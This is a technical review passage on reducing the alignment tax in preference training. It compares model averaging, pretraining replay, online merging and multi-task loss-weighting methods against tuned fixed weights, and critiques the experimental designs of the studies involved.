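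Training with a fixed weight benefits from the same curvature and can do better than averaging. Let $\theta_0 = (0,0)$ and $\theta_1 = (1,1)$, with a preference loss of $\tfrac12[(1-x)^2 + (1-y)^2]$ and a language modeling loss of $\tfrac12[10x^2 + y^2]$. Averaging with $\alpha = 0.5$ gives a preference loss of 0.25 and a language modeling loss of 1.38. Minimizing the weighted sum with $\gamma$ of about 0.22 reaches the same preference loss at $(0.32, 0.82)$, where the language modeling loss is 0.84. The weighted sum moves $x$ less than $y$ because the language modeling loss rises faster along $x$, while averaging moves both parameters equally.

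With convex losses, model averaging cannot beat a fully trained sweep over $\gamma$ on the two losses. When averaging does beat replay in practice, the cause must be something missing from this analysis, such as noisy gradients, poorly chosen replay data, or benchmarks that don't track the language modeling loss.

### The OpenLLaMA comparison

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, by Lin and colleagues (2023, revised 2024), is the founding study of averaging as a remedy for the alignment tax. They chose OpenLLaMA-3B partly because its pretraining data are public. They fine-tuned it on ShareGPT conversations to get $\theta_0$, then trained $\theta_0$ on helpfulness and harmlessness with rejection sampling fine-tuning. This method generates 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, trains on the highest-reward response to each, and repeats.

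Reading comprehension and translation fell steadily as the reward rose, while commonsense question answering improved at first and then declined. Lin and colleagues compared these ways of limiting the damage without pretraining data:

- stopping after 2, 4, 6 or 8 of the 10 rounds
- penalizing the distance from $\theta_0$ in parameter space, with five strengths each for two kinds of penalty
- training only small added matrices (LoRA)
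- penalizing changes in the model's outputs, with three strengths
- a moving average of the weights during training
- averaging the models before and after RLHF

Every method reduced the alignment tax but also lowered reward. Model averaging reached a better Pareto front than nearly every other method. It also beat the KL penalty in PPO, tested at coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Smaller coefficients made PPO collapse before it reached its best reward, so the high-reward end of the KL curve is missing.

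Lin and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.2$, which they say reduces the tax without hurting the reward. This is puzzling because, by their formula, that model is only a fifth of the way to the RLHF model, and in the quadratic example it would keep just 36% of the improvement. Either the reward rises very early along the line, or the plots use the opposite convention for $\alpha$.

They also averaged different layers separately. When they averaged only the first eight of the 26 layers and left the rest as RLHF had trained them, the reward and the benchmark scores improved. They suggest that early layers compute features useful for both objectives, such as good representations of words, and that averaging two networks with different features makes it less likely that all the features fail on the same input. Their proof covers a one-layer classifier, so for a transformer it is more of an analogy.

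Their refined method, heterogeneous model averaging (HMA), builds on this:

1. Split the network into three blocks of layers, each with its own ratio.
2. Generate responses from the RLHF model and keep about 2,000 with high rewards.
3. Choose the ratios that make those responses most likely, while holding their mean at a set value.

In the two-parameter example, separate ratios of 0.32 for $x$ and 0.82 for $y$ would reproduce the fixed-weight solution exactly. HMA can't target that solution because it doesn't measure forgetting and limits it by fixing the mean ratio. It still gave a better Pareto front than uniform averaging after rejection sampling, PPO and DPO. Using six or nine blocks gave slightly worse results than using three, probably because the extra ratios overfit the reward.

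On Zephyr-7B-β, a public model trained with DPO, HMA raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.10% to 9.32%, reading comprehension from 37.47 to 38.93 and translation from 36.55 to 37.23. The win rate is measured on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, so its 1.2-point gain is only slightly more than one standard error. The benchmark gains are also small, but all the scores rose, and a second Zephyr model showed the same pattern.

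### Replay against averaging

An appendix to the same study compares averaging with replay of real pretraining text during preference training. This seems to be the only direct comparison of the two in that setting. For replay, Lin and colleagues added a next-token loss on randomly chosen pretraining text, with weights of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on commonsense questions and translation.

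They attribute the two losses to limited coverage. The preference data came to 400 million tokens and the pretraining corpus to 1.2 trillion, so replay could show the model only a small fraction of what it had learned. They give this fraction as about 0.01% of the corpus in the main text and 0.03% in the appendix, but four times 400 million tokens is 0.13%.

Low coverage is a weak explanation. Replay doesn't need to revisit every document, because a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient for the whole corpus. InstructGPT was trained on at most about 1% as much replay text as GPT-3's training had used, and it recovered most of its translation score. Coverage could still matter for a skill that rarely appears in the corpus, since a random sample would contain very few examples of it.

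Lin and colleagues swept the replay weight over a sixteenfold range, which is more than most studies do for a baseline. But they set the weight only through the amount of data, so a weight of 4 meant four times as much pretraining text as preference text in each batch. A low weight therefore always came with few pretraining documents and a noisy gradient. OpenAI had varied the weight and the number of documents separately and found that the number of documents mattered at a constant weight $\gamma$. Lin and colleagues describe a learning-rate search for rejection sampling but none for replay, and they stopped at a weight of 4 without showing that a higher weight would do worse.

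Two features of the design also favored averaging. First, Lin and colleagues measured the alignment tax relative to $\theta_0$, the instruction-tuned model, and averaging moves the parameters straight back toward $\theta_0$. Replay pulls the model toward pretraining text, which doesn't specifically protect skills it learned from ShareGPT. Second, the replay runs didn't use reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the starting model on the best responses from an earlier run, so both losses were next-token losses.

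The result still challenges the case for replay, because averaging needs no pretraining data and very little computation. A developer could also combine the two methods by training with a modest $\gamma$ and then averaging the trained model with $\theta_0$, but the study did not test this.

### Merging at every step

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, found that averaging after training lowered preference scores in most of their tests. They proposed merging during training instead. Their optimizer OnDARE changes each step to

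$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,F(\Delta_t) + \alpha\,F(\tau)$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the step Adam would take, $\tau$ is the total change that SFT made to the pretrained model, and $F$ keeps a random share of the entries and sets the others to zero. They present this as merging with the SFT model. But training starts from the SFT model, so adding more of $\tau$ pushes the parameters further along the path SFT took, not back to where it ended.

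Each cell in the table gives the average benchmark score, followed by the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures preference. All the trained models used DPO.

| Model | Before DPO | Plain DPO | Averaged afterwards | OnDARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 41.8 / 3.99 | 41.8 / 4.79 | 42.0 / 3.83 | 42.3 / 4.84 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 57.3 / 10.71 | 58.4 / 11.66 | 58.2 / 10.01 | 59.5 / 11.94 |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.7 / 22.92 | 58.0 / 24.10 | 56.8 / 24.12 | 59.3 / 25.67 |

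OnDARE had the best scores for all three models, but there was little alignment tax to remove, since plain DPO left the benchmark average unchanged on the smallest model and raised it on the other two. Both averaged Qwen models scored lower on AlpacaEval than either of the models they were made from, and the averaged Llama model did the same on benchmarks. Averaging two models shouldn't normally produce a score below both, so noise or the choice of merging settings may account for part of the drop. Lu and colleagues report a single point for each merging method rather than the trade-off curve that averaging can provide.

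OnDARE also has a trade-off, which $\alpha$ controls. When Lu and colleagues varied $\alpha$ on the smallest model, the highest benchmark average was 41.8, no better than plain DPO, while scores on MT-Bench, another preference test, kept improving as $\alpha$ shrank. They also varied the merging interval from 5 to 200 steps. Less frequent merging lowered MT-Bench scores more than benchmark scores, so merging during training seems to help more by raising reward than by reducing forgetting.

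### Later tests of merging

Later studies disagree about how well averaging protects skills. Post-training tends to damage calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that merging a pretrained model with its instruction-tuned version restores calibration while keeping or improving accuracy. A benchmark that measures only accuracy would not show this recovery.

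Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, reached the more negative conclusion that merging "does not reliably mitigate forgetting". They count forgetting question by question, because an average can hide it. If 15% of all questions go from right to wrong and 5% go from wrong to right, the model's score falls by only 10 points. They also subtract the losses that guessing would produce. On a four-option test where accuracy drops from 80% to 70%, their formula puts those losses at 2 points.

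Harmon and colleagues examined many kinds of post-training, mostly in public models, so their finding is not specifically about RLHF. But it suggests that a Pareto front based on average scores, as in the OpenLLaMA study, could overstate how much old knowledge model averaging restores.

Thede and colleagues provide the most direct recent comparison of averaging with replay, though in continued pretraining. They averaged the original model with one trained on new text alone. With Nemotron 12B, the averaged models learned more of the new domain than models trained with Replay on Demand but forgot substantially more. This result favors replay for developers who care mainly about retention, whereas averaging did better on two of the three benchmarks in the OpenLLaMA study.

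### Trade-offs between two preferences

Much of the work on Pareto fronts in language models studies tradeoffs between two kinds of preference, without a language modeling loss. The same methods can be used when one objective is a language modeling loss, but the results may differ because two preference datasets have the same format and often similar prompts, unlike a set of chats and a web corpus.

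Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared two ways to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. One is to train a single model with DPO on a mixture of datasets, and the other is to merge several models, each trained on one kind of preference. On Llama-3-8B, the best of three mixtures improved the scores by an average of 10.16%, plain averaging of the models by 7.39%, and their own merging method, RESM, by 14.97%. On Mistral-7B, the corresponding gains were 1.53%, 0.04% and 3.36%.

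Most of RESM's lead on Llama comes from OR-Bench, which Yang and colleagues use to test for unwarranted refusals. The score on it rose from 26.97 to 69.27 with RESM and to 50.11 with the best mixture. On the other harmlessness benchmark, the mixture scored 92.10 and RESM 89.92. They also tried twelve existing merging methods but only three mixtures, which gave merging more chances to produce a high score.

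The "helpfulness" average in this study consists mostly of math, coding and knowledge tests, so it also serves as a check for an alignment tax. It rose from 58.79 to 60.35 with the best data mixture, 59.63 with plain averaging and 59.62 with RESM. None of the three methods caused a tax on average, and mixing data did slightly better than merging.

In *PEO* (2025), averaging a helpful model with a harmless one produced a smooth Pareto front, but every point on it lost some helpfulness or some harmlessness. The paper's method, which extrapolates beyond the trained models, reached a better front. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) studies the trade-off between helpfulness and verbosity. Ordinary DPO on mixed data gave one trade-off per training run, while the paper's method covered a wider range by recombining models with different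 coefficients.

### Preferences during pretraining

All these methods start from a model that has already learned to imitate its training text, including the parts people dislike. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, instead built preferences into pretraining. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code, and they compared five ways of using the ratings:

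- Filtering drops documents with low average scores.
- Conditional training puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each segment and trains on everything. At generation time, the user supplies the "good" marker.
- Unlikelihood training raises the probability of good segments and lowers that of bad ones, with a fixed weight on the second part.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's next-token loss by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.
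- Advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting an estimate of the expected score.

The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The tasks were to avoid toxic text, avoid personal information and follow the style guide for Python code. Korbak and colleagues measured how often each model's samples violated the preference, and plotted this against the model's KL divergence from GPT-3 (or, for code, from OpenAI's Codex). They used KL divergence as a proxy for general ability.

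Conditional training was the only method on the Pareto front in all three tasks. It cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011, and it roughly matched ordinary pretraining on language benchmarks. On code, filtering produced fewer style violations than conditional training. It was also the only method to match ordinary pretraining on HumanEval, a test of writing working programs, when models had 100 attempts at each problem. Unlikelihood training, the closest of the five methods to a fixed weighting of two opposed losses, worked well against toxicity but helped only slightly in the other two tasks.

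Conditional training probably does well because it removes much of the conflict instead of trading one objective off against the other. The model still learns to predict toxic sentences, but after a different marker from the one the user chooses, so a low language modeling loss no longer requires toxic text after the user's marker. Chat formatting might reduce the conflict in the same way.

Korbak and colleagues also pretrained models normally and introduced the preferences only for the last half or the last tenth of training. For personal information, the score was 0.0013 with conditional training throughout, 0.0018 when it covered the last half and 0.0023 when it covered the last tenth. Starting earlier also meant training on more rated text, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the feedback's timing from that of its amount. The study used the same scorers for training and evaluation,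 so it's unclear how much of the improvement people would notice.

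## Specialized multi-task methods against tuned fixed weights

No published study appears to compare gradient projection or adaptive weights with a well-tuned fixed weight for combining a preference loss and a pretraining loss. Researchers in multi-task learning have made the equivalent comparison many times, mostly on image benchmarks. Papers that introduced specialized methods, such as PCGrad, MGDA and GradNorm, usually reported that their methods beat a plain weighted sum of the losses. Two studies from 2022 repeated the comparisons with stronger baselines, and most of the advantage disappeared.

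### Equal weights with ordinary regularization

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, tested the simplest rule, which adds the losses with every weight set to 1. They combined it with the regularization usual in single-task training, such as dropout, weight decay and early stopping. This baseline matched the specialized methods on Multi-MNIST (two overlapping handwritten digits), Cityscapes (street scenes) and CelebA (40 attributes of a face). On CelebA, its error rate was 9.1%, compared with 9.07% for PCGrad, 9.02% for GradDrop (which randomly drops gradient entries of one sign) and 9.78% for MGDA.

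Kurin and colleagues ran their reinforcement learning test on Meta-World, where ordinary joint training had learned fewer than half the robot-arm tasks in the original PCGrad experiments. When they added standard stabilization techniques to joint training, equal weights did about as well as the specialized methods on both the 10-task and 50-task versions. PCGrad's average success rate on the 50 tasks was slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. They reused the 10-task training settings for the 50-task version, so better tuning there could still favor either side. Even so, much of PCGrad's original advantage probably came from a weak baseline.

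They attribute the earlier results to regularization, meaning anything that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. PCGrad can stop before the summed loss reaches its minimum, and other methods add randomness to the updates. Both effects can raise test scores on a benchmark where networks overfit, but weight decay and early stopping can do the same with almost no extra computation. Some specialized methods trained up to 35 times more slowly than equal weighting.

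### A weight sweep in translation

Translation models train on a next-token loss, which makes multilingual translation the standard multi-task problem closest to language modeling. In 2020, Zirui Wang and three colleagues used it to make one of the better-known arguments for editing gradients. They found that gradients from related languages agreed more, and that higher agreement was correlated with better models. PCGrad changes gradients only when their cosine is negative, so it does nothing when a pair's cosine drops from its usual 0.4 to 0.1. Their method, Gradient Vaccine, keeps a running average of each pair's cosine and adds some of one gradient to the other when the current value falls below that average. They reported that this improved multilingual translation. With two losses, the combined step is still a weighted sum of the original gradients, so the method is again a way of choosing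 weights.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tested whether a sweep over fixed weights would do as well as specialized multi-task methods. They trained models to translate English into French and one of Chinese, German or Romanian. They kept the models small, at 120 million parameters, to make the two languages compete for capacity. For each pair, they trained 54 models, covering nine sampling rates, from 10% to 90% French, and six learning rates. Sampling a language more often has the same effect, on average, as giving its loss a larger weight.

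They then trained with PCGrad, MGDA, GradNorm, IMTL and randomly drawn weights, using the same batch size and number of steps. They tried the same six learning rates for each method as for each fixed weight, and for GradNorm they also tried six values of its setting $\alpha$.

For French with Chinese and French with German, every specialized method ended on the front that the fixed weights had already traced. In most runs, the adaptive weights hardly moved during training, so the methods had in effect picked a fixed weight. This explanation differs from the one Kurin and colleagues gave, because it doesn't require the methods to regularize anything. They may beat equal weights by landing on a better point of the front, which a sweep of fixed weights would also find.

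Computing a separate gradient for each language cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. With fixed weights, Xin and colleagues could train a model with four times as many layers in the same time. The larger model improved results in both languages, which none of the specialized methods did.

French with Romanian gave different results because the Romanian dataset has only 610,320 examples, compared with 41 million for French. The training losses formed the usual front, but on test data, fixed weighting with sampling rates close to 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best result for both languages. The specialized methods settled near equal weights and did clearly worse. Overfitting is the likely reason if the batch size of 1,024 counts sentence pairs, since a full run at equal weights would then repeat every Romanian example more than 300 times. This result is hard to reconcile with the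 idea that specialized methods regularize well.

Some departures from a fixed weight help when the datasets are this unequal. In 2023, Dami Choi, Derrick Xin and colleagues trained on the larger dataset first and then on a mixture of both. They reported a better trade-off than with fixed weights used from the start, in both translation and multilingual language modeling. Their method changes the weights only once, on a schedule, and doesn't require measuring gradient angles. PPO-ptx already follows the same order, training on pretraining text first and then on a mixture of text and preferences.

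### Tuning and the choice of score

Xin and colleagues also looked at how earlier papers could have found such large gains. Researchers often try only three learning rates, each ten times the last, so Xin and colleagues simulated nine such searches with different starting values. The standard deviation of the best result across searches was six to seven times the standard deviation across reruns of the best setting with new random seeds. Error bars from repeated seeds would therefore miss most of the uncertainty.

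On CelebA, learning rate and weight decay affected the error far more than the choice of method did. Published error rates for MGDA on this dataset range from 8.25% to 10.82%. Some papers may also have reported scores on the validation data they used for tuning. When Xin and colleagues trained with fixed weights, the best validation error was 8.73% and the corresponding test error was 9.23%. That half-point gap is about twice the lead originally reported for PCGrad over MGDA.

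Any single score also favors methods whose trade-off between tasks happens to suit the score's weighting. MGDA ranked above PCGrad and GradNorm when French had 90% of the evaluation weight and Chinese had 10%, but below them when the two were weighted equally. Under every evaluation weighting, a suitable fixed training weight did at least as well as all three methods.

The two 2022 studies disagree about whether equal weights are good enough. On Cityscapes, the segmentation loss is about ten times as large as the depth loss, and Xin and colleagues found that most of the best test results came from giving segmentation a weight below 0.2. This supports tuning the weights rather than setting them equal. There is no reason to expect $\gamma = 1$ to work for a preference loss and a language modeling loss, because their units are unrelated.

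They tested only supervised learning and left reinforcement learning and self-supervised learning as open questions. PPO-ptx combines those two untested kinds, with a reinforcement learning loss from RLHF and a self-supervised loss from predicting web text. The language modeling loss is closer to the supervised losses they tested, since it has nearly the same form as a translation loss.

### Compromises that fixed weights can't reach

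With convex losses, no method can beat a complete sweep of fixed weights trained to convergence, but neural network losses aren't convex. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023), Hu, Xian and colleagues proved that fixed weights can miss part of the Pareto front even in a very simple network.

Their network has one shared layer $W$ and a separate output layer $a_i$ for each of $k$ tasks, with no nonlinearity:

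$$f_i(x) = x^\top W a_i$$

The width $q$ of the shared layer is the number of features the tasks share. If $q$ is at least $k$, the network can fit every task as well as a separate linear model would. The Pareto front is then a single point, and any positive task weights reach it. If $q$ is smaller, the tasks compete for features.

With a single shared feature, the result depends on how the tasks' ideal predictions correlate. Write $\hat y_i$ for the best linear prediction on task $i$. The output layer can flip the sign of the feature for free, so the sign of each $\hat y_i$ doesn't matter. Fixed weights reach the whole front if it is possible to choose signs $s_i = \pm 1$ so that

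$$s_i s_j \langle \hat y_i, \hat y_j\rangle \ge 0 \quad \text{for every pair of tasks}$$

Under some technical assumptions, fixed weights miss part of the front if no choice of sign flips makes all the correlations between tasks positive. Suppose three tasks are all negatively correlated with one another. Flipping the first task's sign makes its correlations with the other two positive, but those two are still negatively correlated. Flipping another sign only moves the negative correlation to a different pair. The front then has a valley in the middle, where the balanced compromises lie, and fixed weights can't reach it.

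With two tasks, the condition always holds, because flipping one sign turns a negative correlation positive. In this model, the failure therefore requires at least three tasks and becomes more likely as tasks are added. If the signs of the correlations were independent coin flips, three tasks would meet the condition half the time and seven tasks about once in 33,000.

Hu and colleagues confirmed the result on SARCOS, a dataset for predicting the forces in a robot arm. They chose three prediction tasks that violate the condition, set $q = 1$ and fitted 100,000 models with random fixed weights. The models clustered near the corners and edges of the front, where one or two tasks do well and the rest do worse. MGDA and a faster variant each found a balanced solution that none of the 100,000 models reached.

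This is the clearest case of a specialized method doing something fixed weights cannot. It doesn't transfer directly to a preference loss and a language modeling loss, because there are only two losses and a large language model has far more than one shared feature. But each loss covers a huge number of different predictions, so treating it as one task in a linear network is a crude approximation. Hu and colleagues also cover only $q = 1$ and $q = k-1$, and say their methods may not extend to nonlinear networks.

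They suggest keeping fixed weights and solving the problem by choosing at random between two trained networks for each input. The expected losses then lie on the straight line between the two networks' losses, which fills in any valley.

### Harder benchmarks

Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, argue that the 2022 studies used problems that were too easy. They tuned equal weighting and 15 alternatives on a version of Multi-MNIST in which the network must identify one digit and redraw the other. They then tested the eight most promising methods on harder problems.

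On Cityscapes, they started from nearly the same two-task setup as the 2022 studies and made it more difficult in steps, comparing equal weights with IMTL. Shrinking the network made little difference. IMTL pulled ahead when they added a third task, and its lead grew when they raised the number of object classes from 7 to 19. On QM9, where a network predicts 11 properties of molecules, all but one of the methods they report beat equal weights. (IMTL and another method, RotoGrad, failed to train properly on this dataset and are missing from the comparison.)

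They also tested whether fixed weights could match these gains. Searching over 11 weights would have taken too much compute, so they took the weights from a specialized method's run, averaged them over the last part of training, and trained again with those averages fixed. The table shows the average percentage change in performance relative to training a separate network for each task.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Fixed weights from a method | Best specialized method |
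|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-MNIST | −8.95 | −3.25 | −2.14 |
| Cityscapes, 19 classes | −5.31 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| QM9 | −135.7 | −53.66 | −53.62 |

The borrowed weights recovered 84% of the best method's advantage on Multi-MNIST, 93% on Cityscapes and nearly all of it on QM9. Most of the benefit therefore came from using better weights than equal ones, as in a similar GradNorm experiment. A search around the borrowed values might have closed the remaining gap.

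On QM9, however, the weights from Nash-MTL's best learning rate gave unstable results when held constant, with scores from about −50% to −95%, so Gama and Grassi had to use the weights from a lower learning rate. Nash-MTL itself was more consistent, so changing the weights during training may have helped stabilize it.

They attribute the specialized methods' advantage to interference between tasks, which they measured as the average cosine between each task's gradient and the mean gradient. The average was about 0.7 for the problems where equal weights did well, 0.45 for the harder Cityscapes versions and 0.3 for QM9. Such values can arise without any conflict. If $k$ gradients are perpendicular and equally long, each has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with their mean, which is 0.71 for two tasks, 0.58 for three and 0.30 for eleven. Unequal lengths lower the average further, to 0.45 for three perpendicular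 gradients when one is five times as long as the others. The measure may therefore reflect the number of tasks and the imbalance between them, both of which better weights can address.

Gama and Grassi did not test language or reinforcement learning tasks. They cite a study of multilingual translation in which larger models reduced interference between languages, but that study used only a plain sum of losses.

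### Finding good weights cheaply

The practical argument for specialized methods is that they need no sweep over weights. Testing five values per weight takes five runs with one mixing weight, but nearly ten million to cover every combination of the ten free weights in QM9.

Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) found in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* that a developer can do much of the search for fixed weights on a smaller model. They trained networks of several widths and depths on pairs of image tasks or image types, with many fixed weights. On DomainNet (photographs, paintings, sketches and other kinds of image) and Taskonomy (indoor scenes), the ranking of the weights changed little with model size. For one DomainNet pair, giving one image type a weight of 0.65 to 0.75 worked better than equal weights. In a smaller test that combined two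 similar image datasets, the exact optimum shifted with model size, so weights found on a small model are a good starting point but may need adjusting for a larger one.

InstructGPT offers some support for this in language models, since OpenAI tuned $\gamma$ at 1.3 billion parameters and found the value acceptable at 175 billion. If compute is proportional to parameters, nine training runs at the smaller size would take about 7% as much compute as one run at the larger size.

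For larger numbers of tasks, Royer and colleagues used population-based training. On DomainNet it worked like this:

1. Train 12 models in parallel with different weights.
2. Every five epochs, replace the worst quarter with copies of the best quarter.
3. Change the copies' weights at random and continue training.
4. At the end, train a new model with the weights this process found.

With all six DomainNet image types and a narrow network, the new model averaged 48.01% accuracy, compared with 46.78% for equal weights, 42.82% for CAGrad and 42.78% for PCGrad. The searched weights lowered accuracy on two of the six types, so part of the gain came from favoring the others. The specialized methods come from settings where every image has labels for every task, which may explain why they did so badly here. On CelebA with a six-layer network, all the methods in the main comparison averaged between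 91.18% and 91.28%, too narrow a range to rank them.

*AutoScale* shortens the search for weights to a single run. To develop it, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) first trained networks on Cityscapes with 19 sets of fixed weights and compared the gradients. In the runs that did well, the weighted gradients had similar lengths, the weighted losses had similar sizes, and the condition number of the gradients was low. This number is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the weighted gradients, and it rises when one gradient dominates or two nearly coincide. The cosine between gradients did not separate good weights from bad ones.

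Royer and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by counting conflicts. On CelebA, the share of conflicting gradient pairs rose toward the end of training while the loss kept falling, with or without PCGrad. The share also depended much more on learning rate and batch size than on model size, even though model size had a large effect on how well joint training worked. Lowering the batch size to make room for separate gradients could therefore change the conflicts the method is supposed to remove.

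AutoScale uses the first fifth of training to choose weights. Every 50 steps, it finds the weights that would have given the lowest condition number (or the most similar gradient lengths) over those steps, then uses them for the next 50. After that phase, it averages the last ten sets of weights and keeps the result fixed. The table shows the average percentage drop in performance relative to separate networks, so lower is better. NYUv2 contains indoor scenes, and NuScenes contains driving data. FAMO and FairGrad are recent adaptive methods.

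| Method | Cityscapes | NYUv2 | NuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 10.62 | 0.97 | 1.14 |
| GradNorm | 12.11 | 0.96 | 1.07 |
| MGDA | 22.88 | 0.11 | 5.57 |
| PCGrad | 10.07 | −1.04 | 4.41 |
| FAMO | −0.92 | −1.73 | 2.87 |
| FairGrad | 0.65 | −6.35 | 0.67 |
| AutoScale, low condition number | −0.03 | −5.67 | −0.37 |
| Best of 20 fixed weightings | −1.42 | −6.73 | −0.44 |

The best of 20 fixed weightings did best on every dataset. But picking the best of 20 runs partly selects for luck, and the leads over FAMO on Cityscapes and FairGrad on NYUv2 are small. Equal weights did badly on Cityscapes, so a paper that used them as its only baseline could report a large gain for several of these methods. Yang, Ikemura and colleagues write that AutoScale beat all the specialized methods on Cityscapes, but FAMO did better by this measure.

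One training run on NuScenes takes 156 hours, so the sweep's 20 runs take 3,120 hours. AutoScale gets close to the sweep's result in slightly more time than one run takes, using weights that stay constant for the last 80% of training.

### What carries over to preference training

The compute needed to search for weights matters much less with two objectives. PPO-ptx has one mixing weight, and anyone who can train the large model can sweep five or nine values on a small one. The search becomes harder if a developer gives separate weights to helpfulness, harmlessness, code, math and several kinds of pretraining text. That would be closer to QM9, where specialized methods did much better than equal weights and a full sweep was infeasible. A method like AutoScale or population-based training could then supply the starting weights.

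The speed argument against specialized methods is also weaker here, because PPO-ptx already computes its two gradients separately.

Starting from a pretrained model is a bigger difference. Xin and colleagues trained their French and Chinese models for 530,000 steps, long enough for differences in how the methods got there to fade. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning took about 4,000 steps and ended before the weighted loss reached its minimum. The theory that favors fixed weights describes the result of training to convergence. In a short run, two methods that would eventually reach the same Pareto front can stop at different distances from it, so a method that approaches it faster could be useful in practice. None of the comparisons above tests this case.

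A pretrained model also upsets rules based on gradient length. With two losses, a low condition number and equal gradient lengths amount to the same rule, which sets the mixing weight to

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert g_{\text{pref}}\rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{LM}}\rVert}$$

Suppose the preference gradient has length 1 throughout. At the start of preference training, the language modeling loss is near its minimum, so its gradient might have length 0.1, which gives a $\gamma$ of 10. As the model forgets, that gradient might grow to 0.5, and $\gamma$ falls to 2. The rule therefore weakens replay as forgetting increases, when more replay is needed. AutoScale would avoid this decline by fixing the weight early, but that weight would be based on the period when the model had forgotten least.

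Noise also distorts this rule. If an estimated policy gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the true one, its typical length is ten times the true length. Matching measured lengths would then make $\gamma$ ten times too large, unless the language modeling gradient were equally noisy. A fixed weight chosen by its effect on held-out scores doesn't have this problem. Among these comparisons, only the Meta-World experiments used reinforcement learning. They combined several simulated robot tasks of the same kind, so they provide little evidence about combining a policy gradient with a next-token loss.

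The translation results are more informative about unequal data. A preference dataset might contain tens of thousands of prompts, while a pretraining corpus contains trillions of tokens. The French and Romanian datasets differed far less in size, yet methods that moved toward equal weights still overfit the smaller one. In preference training, the smaller dataset is the one the model is supposed to learn, and too much weight on it could lead to memorized pairs or an over-optimized reward. A sweep scored on held-out preferences would reveal either problem, but a rule that uses only training gradients would not.

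Finally, most multi-task benchmarks treat all tasks alike and compare the average result with separately trained networks. A developer trying to limit the alignment tax instead wants to raise the preference score without losing general skills. Lowering the language modeling loss below its starting level has little value for this purpose, so a method that spreads improvement evenly wastes part of each step. Comparing models at the same preference score also puts a method that produces only one compromise at a disadvantage against a sweep of fixed weights.
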